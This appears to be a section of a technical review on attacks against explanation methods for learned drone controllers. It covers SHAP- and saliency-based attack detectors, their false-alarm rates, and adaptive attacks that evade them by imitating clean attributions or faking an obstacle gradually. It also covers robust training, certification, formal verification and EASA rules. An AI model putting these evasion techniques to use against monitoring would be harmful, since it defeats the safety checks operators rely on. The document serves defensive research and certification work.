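The attack cut the share of runs in which the drone completed the test course from 80 to 35 per cent, a fall of 45 percentage points. Hickling and colleagues use this fair comparison in their abstract, but in discussing the result they measure the fall from 97 per cent. The drone reached 97 per cent, without an attack, with the help of an artificial potential field, which turns it away from nearby obstacles as if they repelled it. Hickling and colleagues switched this aid off for the attacked runs, so its absence accounts for the other 17 points.

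They switched the aid off to represent a drone that cannot recognise obstacles while under attack. In the simulator, however, the aid took the obstacles' positions from the course layout, not the depth image, so the attack could not have disabled it. A real drone would need a vision system to locate the obstacles, and a perturbation designed for the controller might or might not mislead that system too. The experiment therefore does not show how many attacked drones would have finished with the aid on. This matters because such an aid might protect the drone better than an alarm does.

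The 45-point fall is still serious for attacks that each lasted only five consecutive time steps. They began at random moments, so many must have come when the drone had room to recover.

### False alarms in flight

Each cycle of the sequence detector takes 0.076 seconds: 0.056 for the controller's command, 0.019 for the SHAP values and 0.001 for the detector's decision. The detector can therefore run about 790 checks a minute. If it mistakes 9 per cent of clean inputs for attacks, it raises about 71 false alarms per minute of undisturbed flight.

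The 9 per cent figure assumes that the detector errs equally often on clean and attacked inputs. With equal numbers of both, 91 per cent accuracy could also mean that the detector raises no false alarms but misses 18 per cent of attacks, or that it catches every attack but raises false alarms on 18 per cent of clean inputs, about 142 a minute.

False alarms matter more because attacks are rare. Suppose a ten-minute flight includes one attack lasting five time steps. A detector that wrongly flags 9 per cent of normal steps and misses 9 per cent of attacked ones would raise about 710 false alarms and four or five correct ones, so fewer than one alarm in a hundred would be real. In the procedure that Hickling and colleagues describe, every alarm stops the drone, so an attacker could keep it from its goal simply by triggering the alarm.

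The defender could reduce false alarms by waiting for several alarms in a row. Requiring three would cut them to about 0.6 a minute if the errors were independent. But successive checks share nine of their ten time steps, so one false alarm will often be followed by another, and the real improvement will be smaller. Waiting also delays the response, and at this speed a five-step attack is over in 0.38 seconds. The defender could instead raise the score needed for an alarm, but would then miss more attacks.

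To average one false alarm an hour, the detector could misclassify only one clean input in 47,000. Hickling and colleagues tested the image detector on 1,000 clean and 1,000 attacked states, too few to establish a rate that low. Even if a detector raised no false alarms on 1,000 independent clean states, its true rate could be about 0.3 per cent, or more than two false alarms a minute. A convincing test would need many hours of clean flight, including flight in unfamiliar places, where unusual attributions may just reflect unusual scenery.

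### Similar detectors on other systems

*Robust Adversarial Attacks Detection for Deep Learning based Relative Pose Estimation* (Wang, Aouf and colleagues, 2023) extends the combination of SHAP values and an LSTM to spacecraft. Its pose network uses camera images to estimate the position and orientation of a satellite that a spacecraft is approaching. These outputs are continuous, like a flight command. The detector was correct 99.21 per cent of the time in simulation and 96.29 per cent on real images from a laboratory model of the approach. The laboratory result is useful evidence that such detectors can work with a real camera. However, the attacks were digital edits, and all used the fast gradient sign method, which is a single step of the attack used on the drone.

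A detector designed in 2023 for drone vision systems uses saliency maps to detect attacks. Its designers trained it on clean photographs and on photographs altered by one attack, then tested it on five attacks. It was most accurate with maps from guided backpropagation, a gradient method that discards negative signals as they pass back through the network. Its average accuracy with these maps was about 99.6 per cent, compared with 93 to 94 per cent with maps from CAM. However, the result is about image classifiers, because all the photographs came from ImageNet and the test involved no pictures taken by drones and no controller.

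All these methods need examples of attacks collected in advance, which is a weakness because a real attacker may use a different attack. *Enhancing Adversarial Robustness of IoT Intrusion Detection via SHAP-based Attribution Fingerprinting* (Sharma, Xue and colleagues, 2025) avoids this by training a detector only on the SHAP values of clean data. The detector protects a network that labels internet traffic from smart devices as harmless or malicious. It is an autoencoder, which compresses its input and then tries to reconstruct it, and its training lets it reconstruct normal patterns well but unfamiliar ones badly. It raises an alarm when the reconstruction error exceeds a limit that 99 per cent of clean validation samples stay below.

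In the test, the detector raised false alarms on 45 of 10,000 clean samples. For three attack methods, each tested on 10,000 attacked samples, it missed 52, 0 and 96 attacks. Overall accuracy was between 99.3 and 99.8 per cent. A competing detector trained on attacked examples raised 265 false alarms and missed between 790 and 3,351 attacks. The published average SHAP values for two of the three attacks are identical for all 39 inputs. Different attacks should not produce identical values, so one set is probably a copying error.

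Traffic records with 39 inputs are much simpler than depth images, so the accuracy may not carry over to a drone. Even if it did, a false-alarm rate of 0.45 per cent would mean between three and four false alarms a minute at the drone's checking rate.

### An attacker who knows about the detector

In all the experiments so far, the attacker tried to fool the protected network and ignored the detector. An adaptive attacker would try to fool both. The joint attack described earlier, which changes a label while keeping the saliency map normal, would need only an extra term that rewards a low detector score. *GraphRectify* (2026), which studies detectors for image classifiers, notes that adaptive attacks can often bypass detectors that otherwise look reliable, and it includes such attacks in its final evaluation.

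Fidel and colleagues left this test to future work and considered it difficult because an attacker cannot directly differentiate the calculation of SHAP values. It is probably less difficult than it sounds, since Ghorbani and colleagues manipulated DeepLIFT, the method behind DeepSHAP, by computing the attack on a smoothed copy of the network.

The most informative test is in *PASA* (Bhusal, Clifford and colleagues, 2024). The detector adds random noise to an image and measures how much the classifier's raw output scores and integrated-gradients attributions change. These changes differ between clean and attacked images, and the detector sets its detection thresholds using only clean images. Bhusal and colleagues then attacked their own detector on CIFAR-10. Each attack in the table fooled the classifier every time.

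| What the attacker does | Detector's AUC | Computing time per image |
|---|---|---|
| Ignores the detector | 0.98 | 0.065 seconds |
| Imitates the clean image's attributions | 0.75 | 26.21 seconds |
| Imitates the clean image's raw scores | 0.76 | 0.32 seconds |
| Imitates both | 0.69 | 28.33 seconds |

A usable alarm needs a low false-alarm rate, which makes an AUC of 0.69 worse than it may sound. If the detector's scores for clean and attacked images follow bell curves of equal width, and false alarms are limited to 1 per cent, a detector with an AUC of 0.98 catches about 72 per cent of attacks. A detector with an AUC of 0.69 catches about 5 per cent under the same conditions.

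Bhusal and colleagues point out that the imitation was imperfect. The highlighted regions of the clean and attacked images overlapped by only 43 per cent on average, which they attribute to a conflict between keeping the false label and restoring the old attributions. A detector could use the remaining difference, though their own detector had difficulty detecting most of it.

*Interpretability is a Kind of Safety* (2023) tries to make evasion harder by combining five detectors, one that uses the image and four that use the outputs of different explainers. Between 26 and 45 per cent of images designed to fool one of the five evaded the combination. Only about 10 per cent of those that evaded it also fooled the classifier, but this offers limited reassurance because the attack targeted only a detector. When Bhusal and colleagues targeted both a detector and the classifier, the classifier gave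 the wrong label every time.

None of these studies attacked a drone controller and its explanation-based detector together, but the sequence detector's design suggests how it could be done. A change of 30 degrees per second in the yaw rate averages 0.6 for each of the 48 image scores and two position scores. This is much harder to hide than the same change spread over all the pixels, which would be invisible, but the attacker can instead imitate a real obstacle.

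Suppose an attacker finds a perturbation that makes the first half of the controller output the same 48 numbers as a real obstacle on the left would. If the bearing and distance also fit that scene, the second half issues the command for an obstacle on the left. As with consistent false sensor data, the detector then receives the same scores as on a clean flight. There are 163,840 pixels to perturb and only 48 numbers to control, which helps the attacker, but whether a small perturbation would be enough is untested.

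The ten-step window makes this harder but does not rule it out. The imaginary obstacle must also appear and move as a real one would, but an attacker could introduce it gradually, much as a slow drift in position helps a spoofer evade a monitor that tracks the critic's value estimates. *Illusory Attacks* (2022) argues that attackers can learn to disturb an agent's observations over time in ways that are hard, or even impossible, to detect statistically.

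### Does a detector still raise the attacker's cost?

A detector that an attacker can evade may still be worth having. *Attribution-driven Causal Analysis for Detection of Adversarial Examples* (2019) makes the basic argument that the attacker has to fool the model and also make the attributions resemble those of a normal input, which common attacks at the time failed to do. In the experiment by Bhusal and colleagues, the combined attack took about 436 times as long as the ordinary one. At 28 seconds per image, preparing a single perturbation would take about 370 of the drone's control cycles, and the scene would have changed completely by then.

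The same experiment shows that this protection is fragile. Imitating only the raw scores took about five times as long as the ordinary attack, rather than 436 times, and reduced the AUC almost as far as imitating the attributions did. An attacker can choose the fastest method that works well enough. Faster computers and attacks prepared before the flight would make computing time even less of an obstacle. The detector's false alarms also burden the defender by interrupting flights that are not under attack.

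Attacks are also taking less human effort to design. *AutoAdvExBench* (2025) measures whether language models can automatically break defences for image classifiers, and describes the task as hard but not intractable for the models of early 2025. Language models have since become much more capable. A defender who relies on attacks being laborious to design should therefore repeat the adaptive tests regularly with current tools, because results from the year of the detector's release will soon understate the danger.

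## Training and proofs that make attributions harder to manipulate

A defender can also make the attributions themselves more robust, so that an attacker must change the input more to alter them. Researchers have tried smoothing the explanation, training the model differently, and proving limits on how much a small perturbation can change the attributions. Nearly all of their tests used image classifiers.

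### Smoothing the explanation

One remedy for a gradient that jumps while the output stands still is SmoothGrad, which averages the attributions over m noisy copies of the input:

ā(x) = (1/m) · Σ a(x + ηⱼ)

Each ηⱼ is random noise with standard deviation σ. Another remedy is to replace every ReLU in the network with softplus, a smooth curve. The table shows both remedies applied to the braking controller max(x₁, x₂), whose gradient switched completely when each signal changed by 0.01.

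| Explanation | Signals (1.00, 0.99) | Signals (0.99, 1.00) |
|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | (1, 0) | (0, 1) |
| Average over noise, σ = 0.01 | (0.76, 0.24) | (0.24, 0.76) |
| Average over noise, σ = 0.1 | (0.53, 0.47) | (0.47, 0.53) |
| Softplus, β = 10 | (0.52, 0.48) | (0.48, 0.52) |

With σ = 0.1, an operator would correctly read both explanations as two obstacles of about equal importance. With σ = 0.01, the size of the attacker's change, much of the switch remains, so the noise must be larger than the perturbations it is meant to resist. But averaging over 50 copies takes 50 runs of the network, which would take over 0.8 seconds on the onboard computer used by He and colleagues, the time for eight commands.

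Softplus needs only one run, but it changes the function. With β = 10, the smoothed controller brakes at 1.064 instead of 1.00. In a deep network, the errors from thousands of such units build up. Mehrpanah, Gamba and Azizpour (2026), in *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Attribution via Implicit Regularization*, replaced the ReLUs in a trained ResNet-50 classifier with softplus. Its explanations became almost impossible to manipulate, but its accuracy on ten kinds of photograph fell from 77 to 10 per cent, the same as guessing. When they used softplus from the start of training, accuracy was 75 per cent.

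A developer could fly the drone with the original controller and use a smoothed copy only for explanations. This wouldn't affect the flight, but the explanations would describe a different network, so the developer would have to check that both networks give similar commands on recorded flights.

### Training the model to have steadier gradients

Training can also reduce how sharply the gradient changes. One way is to add a penalty on the gradient's size:

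minimise L(F(x), y) + λ · ‖∇ₓ log p(y | x)‖²

L is the usual training loss, p(y | x) is the probability that the classifier gives to the correct label y, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Adversarial training instead searches for the worst small perturbation of each training image and teaches the model to label the altered image correctly:

minimise over the weights: max L(F(x + δ), y), with |δᵢ| ≤ ε for every pixel i

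Mehrpanah and colleagues propose a method that needs less computation. They raise the learning rate, which is the size of the steps in which training adjusts the weights. Large steps tend to overshoot narrow valleys in the loss, so training settles where small changes to the weights have little effect on the loss. They prove that, under certain assumptions, such a network's output also curves less with respect to its input. They call this implicit regularisation because it adds nothing to the training objective.

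To compare the methods, they attacked the plain-gradient explanation on Imagenette, a ten-class part of ImageNet. The attack searches for the perturbation that turns the explanation most while changing the output least. The sensitivity in the table ranges from near 0, for an explanation that hardly moves, to about 2. A value of 0.61 corresponds to a turn of roughly 36 degrees, and 0.10 to about 6 degrees. ViT-B/16 is a transformer, a network that uses attention weights to combine information from different parts of the image.

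| Training | ResNet-50: accuracy, sensitivity | ViT-B/16: accuracy, sensitivity | Extra cost of each training step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 77%, 0.61 | 67%, 0.11 | None |
| Softplus from the start | 75%, 0.10 | 63%, 0.07 | None |
| Gradient penalty | 84%, 0.11 | 74%, 0.08 | About four times slower |
| Adversarial training | 78%, 0.21 | 68%, 0.08 | One more forward and backward pass |
| Higher learning rate | 83%, 0.10 | 73%, 0.07 | None |

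On ResNet-50, the higher learning rate cut sensitivity by about five-sixths without extra computation, and accuracy went up. The accuracy gain may simply reflect better training, since the 77 per cent in the table is a weak starting point. Bhusal, Alam and Rastogi (2026), in *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps*, reached 96.3 per cent on the same ten classes with ordinary training. Better training is less likely to explain the drop in sensitivity, because the softplus network was just as steady without being more accurate.

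The proof assumes that training has nearly converged and that the loss is smooth, but a ReLU network's loss is not strictly smooth. Reinforcement learning fits these assumptions even less well, because a controller's training data change as its behaviour changes, and large training steps can make it lose the ability to fly. The method takes little enough compute to try, but the developer would have to measure sensitivity and course completion together.

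The improvement also depends on the kind of explanation. Some explainers for transformers use attention weights, which sum to one in a standard transformer, instead of gradients. Mehrpanah and colleagues found that methods that stabilized the gradients often failed to stabilize the attention weights. A higher learning rate can make these weights easier to manipulate, because it lets attention concentrate on a few places, and concentrated attention can shift further. The drone controllers described so far are convolutional, so this matters mainly for future designs.

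### Blurring the feature maps

Bhusal, Alam and Rastogi combined adversarial training with a small extra block near the start of the network. If A is the set of feature maps at that point, the block computes

A + C(G(A))

where G blurs each map slightly and C is a learned mixture of the blurred maps. The blur removes fine-grained fluctuations that would otherwise reach the gradient. They tested the plain gradient and integrated gradients on three image collections. The table shows the accuracy on unaltered images, followed by the accuracy under attack.

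| Images | Ordinary training | Adversarial training | Adversarial training with blur |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | 89.9%, 9.5% | 79.9%, 67.7% | 80.3%, 66.8% |
| CIFAR-10 | 90.9%, 4.8% | 80.5%, 54.3% | 80.8%, 53.9% |
| Imagenette | 96.3%, 1.6% | 70.8%, 12.2% | 66.6%, 13.5% |

Ordinary accuracy falls by about 10 points on the small images and by almost 30 on Imagenette, where the benefit under attack is also smallest. A drone would be unusable if its rate of completed courses fell by a similar amount.

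In return, the saliency maps concentrated on fewer pixels and changed less when the researchers added random noise to the image. But adversarial training worsened relative output stability, which divides the change in the explanation by the change in the output, in all six comparisons. On Fashion-MNIST with the plain gradient, the score rose from 11.03 to 13.12 (lower is better). Adding the blur reduced it to 11.77, but in the main results the blur never brought the score back to the level of ordinary training. Part of the increase may come from the denominator, because adversarial training makes the output change less. Still, an attacker on explanations wants to change the explanation a lot while changing the output little.

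All these stability tests used random noise. Ghorbani and colleagues found that deliberate attacks disturb explanations far more than noise of the same size, so the results are weak evidence that the new explanations are secure. Testing their security requires attacking them directly.

### Training on the explanation itself

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Explanation-Guided Adversarial Training for Robust and Interpretable Models*, put the explanation into the training objective. For each image x, they compute an attacked version x̃ and penalise

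KL(F(x), F(x̃)) + λ · ‖a(x) − a(x̃)‖

KL measures how much the predicted probabilities differ, and a is the Grad-CAM map. A further term moves the map closer to a reference picture of the regions the model should use. Experts usually have to draw such references by hand, but Chen and colleagues use the image itself, converted to greyscale.

Chen and colleagues tested a ResNet-50 on eight collections of photographs, four of them from wildlife cameras. The attack could change each pixel by up to 0.02, or about five brightness levels out of 255. The model correctly labelled between 4 and 39 per cent of the attacked images after ordinary training, and between 42 and 98 per cent after training with the new method. Its accuracy on unaltered images stayed within three percentage points of ordinary training and was often slightly higher. They report that the method increased training time by 16 per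 cent. However, the attacks tried to change only the label, not the explanation.

The greyscale reference would be a poor choice for a drone because it rewards the model for highlighting whatever is bright. In a depth image, brightness represents distance, so if distant surfaces are bright, training would push the explanation towards the background and away from a tree ahead.

### Is a stable explanation also a faithful one?

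An explainer that returned the same picture for every input would be perfectly stable but useless. A stable explanation must also be shown to describe what the model computes, and training studies have found mixed evidence of this.

Chen and colleagues measured how the classifier's confidence changed when they removed the highlighted region and when they kept only that region. Removing it reduced confidence more than under ordinary training in seven of the eight collections, so the model did use the region. But keeping only the region also reduced confidence more than under ordinary training in seven of the eight. At one camera location, the loss rose from 15 to 52 percentage points. The model therefore also relied on something outside the region that the map didn't show.

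Bhusal, Alam and Rastogi removed the highest-scoring pixels and measured how much accuracy fell. With integrated gradients, their method scored better than ordinary training on CIFAR-10 (0.49 against 0.42) and Imagenette (0.38 against 0.33), but worse on Fashion-MNIST (0.28 against 0.32). They also showed plain-gradient maps to 65 graduate students with experience in computer vision, who rated their trust in the classification from 1 to 5. The average was 3.14 with their method and 2.02 with ordinary training. The ratings reflect how the maps look, because the students did not have to tell right decisions from wrong ones. A convincing false map would presumably score well too.

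A more basic concern is that training on explanations can teach a network to produce a particular explanation without changing what it relies on. Chen and colleagues' reference term has the same form as the explanation term in Noppel and colleagues' backdoors, except that the developer picks the target instead of the attacker. Anyone who trains a controller this way should check it with an explainer that was not used in the training.

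Averaging attributions over noisy copies of an image can also produce an explanation of the wrong command. If an attacker's perturbation changes the command only in a tiny region around the altered image, most of the noisy copies fall outside that region. The average then explains the commands the controller would normally have given, while the drone carries out the attacker's. Steady attributions make attacks harder to detect with an alarm that looks for unusual attributions. A defender may therefore need a steady explainer for people and a sensitive one for the alarm.

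### A certificate for each pixel

The methods described so far make manipulation harder, but a better attack might weaken their protection. A certificate rules out manipulation by any perturbation below a stated size, including perturbations from attacks not yet devised. In *Pixel-level Certified Explanations via Randomized Smoothing*, Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2025) certify explanations pixel by pixel, using a method that works with any explainer.

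1. Compute the attributions and label each pixel 1 if it is among the top K per cent and 0 otherwise.
2. Add random noise with standard deviation σ to every input value and compute the labels again. Repeat this many times.
3. Count how often each pixel received each label.
4. Certify the more frequent label if its true share of the votes is above a threshold τ, allowing for the uncertainty of a limited sample. Otherwise abstain on that pixel.

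The certified radius is

R = σ · Φ⁻¹(τ)

where Φ(z) is the share of a bell curve that lies below z standard deviations. The formula follows from how much two clouds of noise overlap. If an attacker moves the input by a distance r, the noisy copies of the new input are still largely the same as before. In the worst case, a vote share of τ drops to Φ(Φ⁻¹(τ) − r/σ), which stays above one half as long as r is less than R. At the edge of the radius the majority may be so thin that a fresh run would abstain, but it cannot switch to the other label.

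With σ = 0.25 and τ = 0.9, Φ⁻¹(0.9) is 1.28 and the radius is about 0.32. Anani and colleagues mostly used σ = 0.15 and τ = 0.75, which gives a radius of 0.10. The distance is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all the inputs, so changing every input by the same amount produces a larger distance in a larger image. If the 163,840 depth values in Hickling and colleagues' controller run from 0 to 1 and an attacker changes each by one brightness level, 1/255, the distance is √163,840 / 255, or about 1.59, which is five times the 0.32 radius. A certificate with that radius would cover a one-level change in only about 6,700 of the values (4 per cent).

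More noise would enlarge the radius, but covering 1.59 with the same threshold requires σ = 1.24. That is more than the whole distance range from nearest to farthest, so no controller could recognise a tree in the resulting image.

A stricter threshold needs more samples. When Anani and colleagues raised τ to 0.95 but kept to 100 samples, they could certify nothing. Even if a pixel gets the same label in all 100 samples, the true share of that label can only be shown to be above 0.933 with 99.9 per cent confidence. Certifying a pixel at 0.95 would take at least 135 samples, even if they all agreed.

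In a comparison of 12 explainers on five ImageNet classifiers, integrated gradients and most other gradient methods had almost no certifiable pixels at the input level. The best results came from layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes scores backwards through the network, and RISE, which covers random parts of the image and averages the effects. RISE used 6,000 masks for each map, so explaining 100 noisy copies of an image takes 600,000 runs of the network. The onboard computer used by He and colleagues would need almost three hours to explain one command this way.

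The comparison also shows that a very stable attribution map can be uninformative. The plain gradient at the last convolutional layer had one of the highest rates of certified pixels, but its map was a nearly constant grid. On composites of four photographs, it located the right photograph no better than chance.

The certificate for an explanation holds even if the drone's command changes. If an attacker alters the yaw rate while staying within the certified radius, the attributions of all certified pixels stay the same, and the operator sees a normal explanation for an abnormal turn. A certificate for the explanation is therefore of little use without one for the command.

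### Proving which inputs are enough

Formal verification asks a different question: which inputs are enough to fix the output? Wu, Wu and Barrett (2022), in *VeriX*, look for a set A of pixels such that, for every altered image x′,

if x′ equals x on A and differs by at most ε elsewhere, then |F(x′) − F(x)| ≤ δ

The program VeriX checks pixels one at a time, starting with those that seem to matter least. For each pixel, it uses a verifier, a program that proves statements about networks, to check whether the output can change by more than δ when that pixel varies together with all those already excluded from the explanation. If the verifier proves that it cannot, VeriX excludes the pixel too. Otherwise, VeriX adds the pixel to the explanation, along with an altered image that changes the output by more than δ.

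In the toy controller, the reading b = −20 and p = 0.8 gives a command of 21.6 degrees per second. With δ set to 1 degree per second, the bearing can be left out of the explanation, because varying it by up to 5 degrees changes the command by at most 0.6. The proximity must be included, because if it can also vary by 0.05, the command can change by more than 2. The explanation is therefore "proximity", with a proof that bearing errors of up to 5 degrees keep the command within δ as long as the proximity is correct.

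Wu, Wu and Barrett applied VeriX to TaxiNet, a network that estimates how far a taxiing aircraft is from the centreline. Its input is a wing-camera picture reduced to 27 by 54 pixels, and its two hidden layers have 20 and 10 units. Because it outputs a distance in metres, it resembles a drone controller more than a classifier does, although it does not steer. The explanations contained the centreline and the more distant edge line. Some also contained empty tarmac, because the estimate depends on there being no line there. An ordinary saliency map can easily miss such evidence.

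| Network | Method | Time for one explanation |
|---|---|---|
| TaxiNet images, two layers of 10 units | VeriX, exact | 115 seconds |
| TaxiNet images, two layers of 30 units | VeriX, exact | 387 seconds |
| TaxiNet images, small convolutional network | VeriX, exact | 8,815 seconds |
| Traffic signs, 106,416 ReLU units | VeriX, approximate | 8,770 seconds |
| Traffic signs, small convolutional network | VeriX+, exact | 185 seconds |
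| Traffic signs, same network | FAME, approximate | 7.4 seconds |

The times come from different computers and different values of ε, so only large differences between them are meaningful. An approximate verifier sometimes fails to prove a true statement, so its explanations remain valid but include unnecessary pixels.

*Explaining, Fast and Slow* (2025) notes that exact verification is NP-complete, so no known method avoids a steep rise in time for the hardest cases. VeriX also needs one proof per pixel. At about 6 seconds per pixel, the rate for the convolutional TaxiNet network, explaining one command from the controller of Hickling and colleagues would take more than 11 days, even if the proofs were no harder.

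The successors save time by freeing many pixels at once. VeriX+, described in *Better Verified Explanations with Applications to Incorrectness and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2024), tests pixels in batches and reduced the time on handwritten digits by up to 90 per cent. *FAME* (Boumazouza, Elsaleh and colleagues, 2026), a project involving Airbus, calculates an upper limit on how far each pixel could push the classifier towards a wrong label. If the limits for a group of pixels add up to less than the classifier's margin, the group can be freed together. Testing the pixels one by one would not justify this, because two pixels that are harmless alone can change the label together. FAME produced the first formal explanations for a ResNet on CIFAR-10, but CIFAR-10 images still have far fewer than 163,840 inputs.

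A drone developer could shrink the problem by verifying only the second half of the controller, which has 50 inputs (48 image features, the bearing and the distance), compared with TaxiNet's 1,458 pixels. But the proof would then cover only small changes to the features, and a small change to the image may cause a large change in the features.

These proofs show that an explanation is faithful for a single input, but not that a slightly different image will get a similar explanation. Even for one image, several sets of pixels can qualify, and the order in which the program checks the pixels determines which set it finds. Someone who controls that order could choose the valid explanation that suits them best, so an auditor should fix the order in advance.

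### Attacks outside the guarantees

Spoofing easily exceeds these limits. In the toy example, the proof covered bearing errors of up to 5 degrees, but the spoofed reading in the earlier example was off by 40. The guarantee covers a false reading within the limit, but the drone still steers for the wrong place.

Backdoor triggers can also be large. Turning a patch the size of Noppel and colleagues' white square from black to white in all three colour channels changes the image by a Euclidean distance of 6.9. A certificate also applies to only one set of weights, so if an attacker replaces the model on the drone, the old certificate does not cover the replacement.

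None of the methods is fast enough to run in flight. The fastest formal explanation in the table takes 7.4 seconds, during which a controller that decides ten times a second issues 74 commands. Developers, certifiers and accident investigators can wait longer, but they would have to choose which moments to examine.

Most of these guarantees cover one decision at a time, but a flight is a sequence of decisions. An attacker can use the full permitted change in every frame, and the errors in the flight path can add up. *Formally Explaining Neural Networks within Reactive Systems* (Bassan, Amir and colleagues, 2023) extends formal explanations to sequences of decisions in two navigation tasks, one on a grid and one with a robot. The direct method joins k copies of the network into one that is k times as large, and the time for each proof may grow exponentially. At ten decisions per second, ten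 seconds of flight would take 100 copies. Bassan and colleagues reduce the work by checking the steps in order and using the rules that link each state to the next. For a drone with a depth camera, such a rule would have to predict the next image from the current image and the command, including trees that have not yet come into view.

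## What aviation regulators ask of explanations and of security

Steadier training and formal proofs reduce accuracy, take more computing time, or both, so a drone manufacturer has little reason to use them unless a regulator or a customer insists. No EU aviation rule in force in December 2026 specifically requires a learned controller's explanation to withstand attack. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), which certifies aircraft designs and drafts the EU's aviation rules, is writing rules for machine learning. It treats explainability and security as separate subjects.

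### Where a drone falls on EASA's levels

In a paper for a September 2026 conference of Asian and Pacific aviation authorities, EASA (2026) classifies AI into four levels by how much of the work and authority stays with a person. The drone examples in the table are illustrations and do not come from EASA.

| Level | What the AI does | Example on a drone |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Gathers and analyses information, with no direct user contact and no link to a decision | Software that cleans up sensor recordings |
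| 1 | Helps a person to obtain information or decide | A display that marks obstacles for the pilot |
| 2 | Decides or acts automatically under human oversight | A controller that steers while a pilot watches and can take over |
| 3 | Operates with little or no human intervention in real time | A controller that flies a delivery route by itself |

The level depends on the operation as well as the network, so the same controller could be at Level 2 on one flight and Level 3 on another. Even at Level 2, a pilot supervises the flight path rather than each command.

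EASA's newest draft divides Level 3 in two, according to mefby's *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), a blog post on the draft's opening chapters. At Level 3A, a person supervises from a distance and steps in when the system raises an alert. At Level 3B, no person is involved.

The level also determines who a false explanation could mislead. At Level 2, it might lead a pilot not to take over. At Level 3A, the operator may look at the drone only after an alert, so an attacker who keeps the attributions looking normal could prevent an attribution-based alarm from going off. At Level 3B, explanations serve engineers, certifiers, investigators and automatic monitors. The draft includes "delegated oversight", in which a separate system does the monitoring instead of a person. If that system relied on attributions, manipulating them would directly threaten flight safety.

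### Two subjects in the concept papers

EASA publishes its thinking in concept papers before it proposes rules. Issue 2 of its concept paper on machine learning, from March 2024, covers Levels 1 and 2. According to its foreword, the paper is not yet "definitive or detailed guidance". But EASA can refer to the paper in an individual certification project, so an applicant may have to deal with its objectives before any general rule exists.

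The explainability objectives concern what each audience needs. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning for assisting Air Traffic Controllers* lists three kinds of explanation in EASA's scheme: for developers, for end users during operation, and for governance and maintenance afterwards. In Issue 2, EASA covers the clarity, detail and timing of explanations for end users, and asks the applicant to ensure that these explanations are valid. EASA also asks for recorded data that can be used to explain the system's behaviour after the flight.

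On security, the applicant should identify the risks to safety that machine learning introduces, document the protections against them, and check that the protections work.

An applicant could meet both sets of objectives without testing the explainer against attacks like those that Ghorbani and colleagues or Slack and colleagues carried out. Information security is part of the opening analysis of the system, explanations for engineers and investigators are part of AI assurance, and explanations for operators are part of human factors. Three teams could each complete one of these parts without having to run such attacks.

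Requiring explanations to be valid does not close this gap. A manipulated saliency map and the explanation of a spoofed reading can both describe the model's calculation correctly, so both could pass a test that checks only this.

The security objectives arguably already cover the explainer. If an operator uses an explanation to decide whether to take over, falsifying it affects safety, and the applicant should include that risk in the security analysis. But an applicant who describes the explanation as merely advisory could leave the risk out. A short objective that explicitly covers the explainer would prevent this.

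The division between technical robustness and transparency predates EASA's papers. *High-Risk AI Systems and the Problem of Identity* (2026) traces the EU's approach to expert guidelines that list the two separately among seven requirements for trustworthy AI. EASA adapted the guidelines' questionnaire for aviation and kept them separate.

EASA (2026) proposed Issue 3 in June, and the consultation closed on 12 August. The proposal adds reinforcement learning and Level 3, including operations in which the human is remote or absent, which brings it closer to the controllers that researchers attack. According to mefby, an applicant would always have to carry out the full security assessment, but the depth of the assurance and human factors work would depend on the system's level and the harm a failure could cause. A low-risk drone might therefore need a full security assessment but only modest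 explanations.

EASA's examples also show that its attention has been mainly on perception. *EASA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Roadmap*, a set of slides by Waller from November 2025, lists detecting other traffic and spotting obstacles on a delivery pad among the uses of AI on drones. A network that turns a depth image directly into a yaw rate is harder to assess, because it has no intermediate list of detected obstacles for an engineer to check.

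### The first proposed rules

EASA began turning this guidance into rules on 10 November 2025 with Notice of Proposed Amendment (NPA) 2025-07, which it describes as detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation. The notice covers AI that assists people (Level 1) or works with them (Level 2), so it doesn't cover drones that fly without continuous human oversight.

In Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*, an article for the aviation training industry, EASA lists technical robustness, explainability and human oversight among the framework's elements. It says explainability should help operators understand a system's limits and "safely intervene when necessary". A manipulated explanation would defeat that purpose, but EASA's public summaries of the proposal do not mention a requirement for explanations to resist manipulation.

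Some of the proposed controls would still make such attacks harder. EASA would not allow a certified system to keep learning in operation, which would block the in-flight poisoning that Huang and colleagues studied. Organisations would have to control and document model updates and keep traceable records for oversight and investigations. These controls would protect explanations best if they also covered the explainer's code, settings and reference sample.

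The proposal is still a draft. Public comments closed in March 2026, and Ryan (2026) reported on 10 September, in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*, that EASA had not yet published its responses. EASA had planned a second proposal for 2026, which is meant to connect the general framework to the regulations for each part of aviation. The terms of reference for this work, EASA's *Artificial intelligence trustworthiness*, list the EU regulations on drone products, operations and airworthiness among those EASA intends to amend.

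The same list includes Part-IS, the EU's information-security rules for aviation organisations, which are already binding. It requires the organisations it covers to run an information security management system, and EASA's *AMC & GM to Part-IS.D.OR* (2025) updates the guidance on doing so. A well-run system should limit who can alter a model file or an update server. But the rules concern how organisations manage their risks, and an organisation can comply without testing whether a small perturbation substantially changes a saliency map. The rules also do not apply to every company that sells small drones.

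### The industry standard, due at the end of December

Regulators often accept an industry standard as a way of showing that a product meets their rules. The European body EUROCAE and the American SAE International are jointly preparing the standard for machine learning in aviation, ED-324/ARP6983.

The ARP6983 / ED-324 standard is meant to fill a gap in the usual approach to aviation software, in which engineers can trace each piece of code back to a requirement. SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a set of slides for an FAA meeting, notes that people cannot directly understand a learned model's design or trace its details back to what the system needs to do. The standard would instead rely on evidence about the data, the training process and the finished model's performance.

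The first issue covers crewed and uncrewed aircraft, but it would not cover a typical learned drone controller. It applies only to models that are trained by supervised learning, which uses examples with known answers, and that stop learning before they enter service. Reinforcement learning is left for the second issue. Information security and human factors are also out of scope, so the standard would not require security tests of an explainer or specify what an operator should see.

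The first issue of the standard also limits how risky a function can be. Aviation engineers give each function a development assurance level from A, where a failure could be catastrophic, to E, where it has no effect on safety. The first issue covers functions only up to level C. If the hazard assessment for a drone flying over people gave level A or B, the developer could not use the standard, however good the controller's explanations were.

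The working group has started separate documents on the missing subjects. EUROCAE's *WG-114* page lists their status.

| Document | Status | Target date |
|---|---|---|
| ED-324, the standard itself | Draft | 31 December 2026 |
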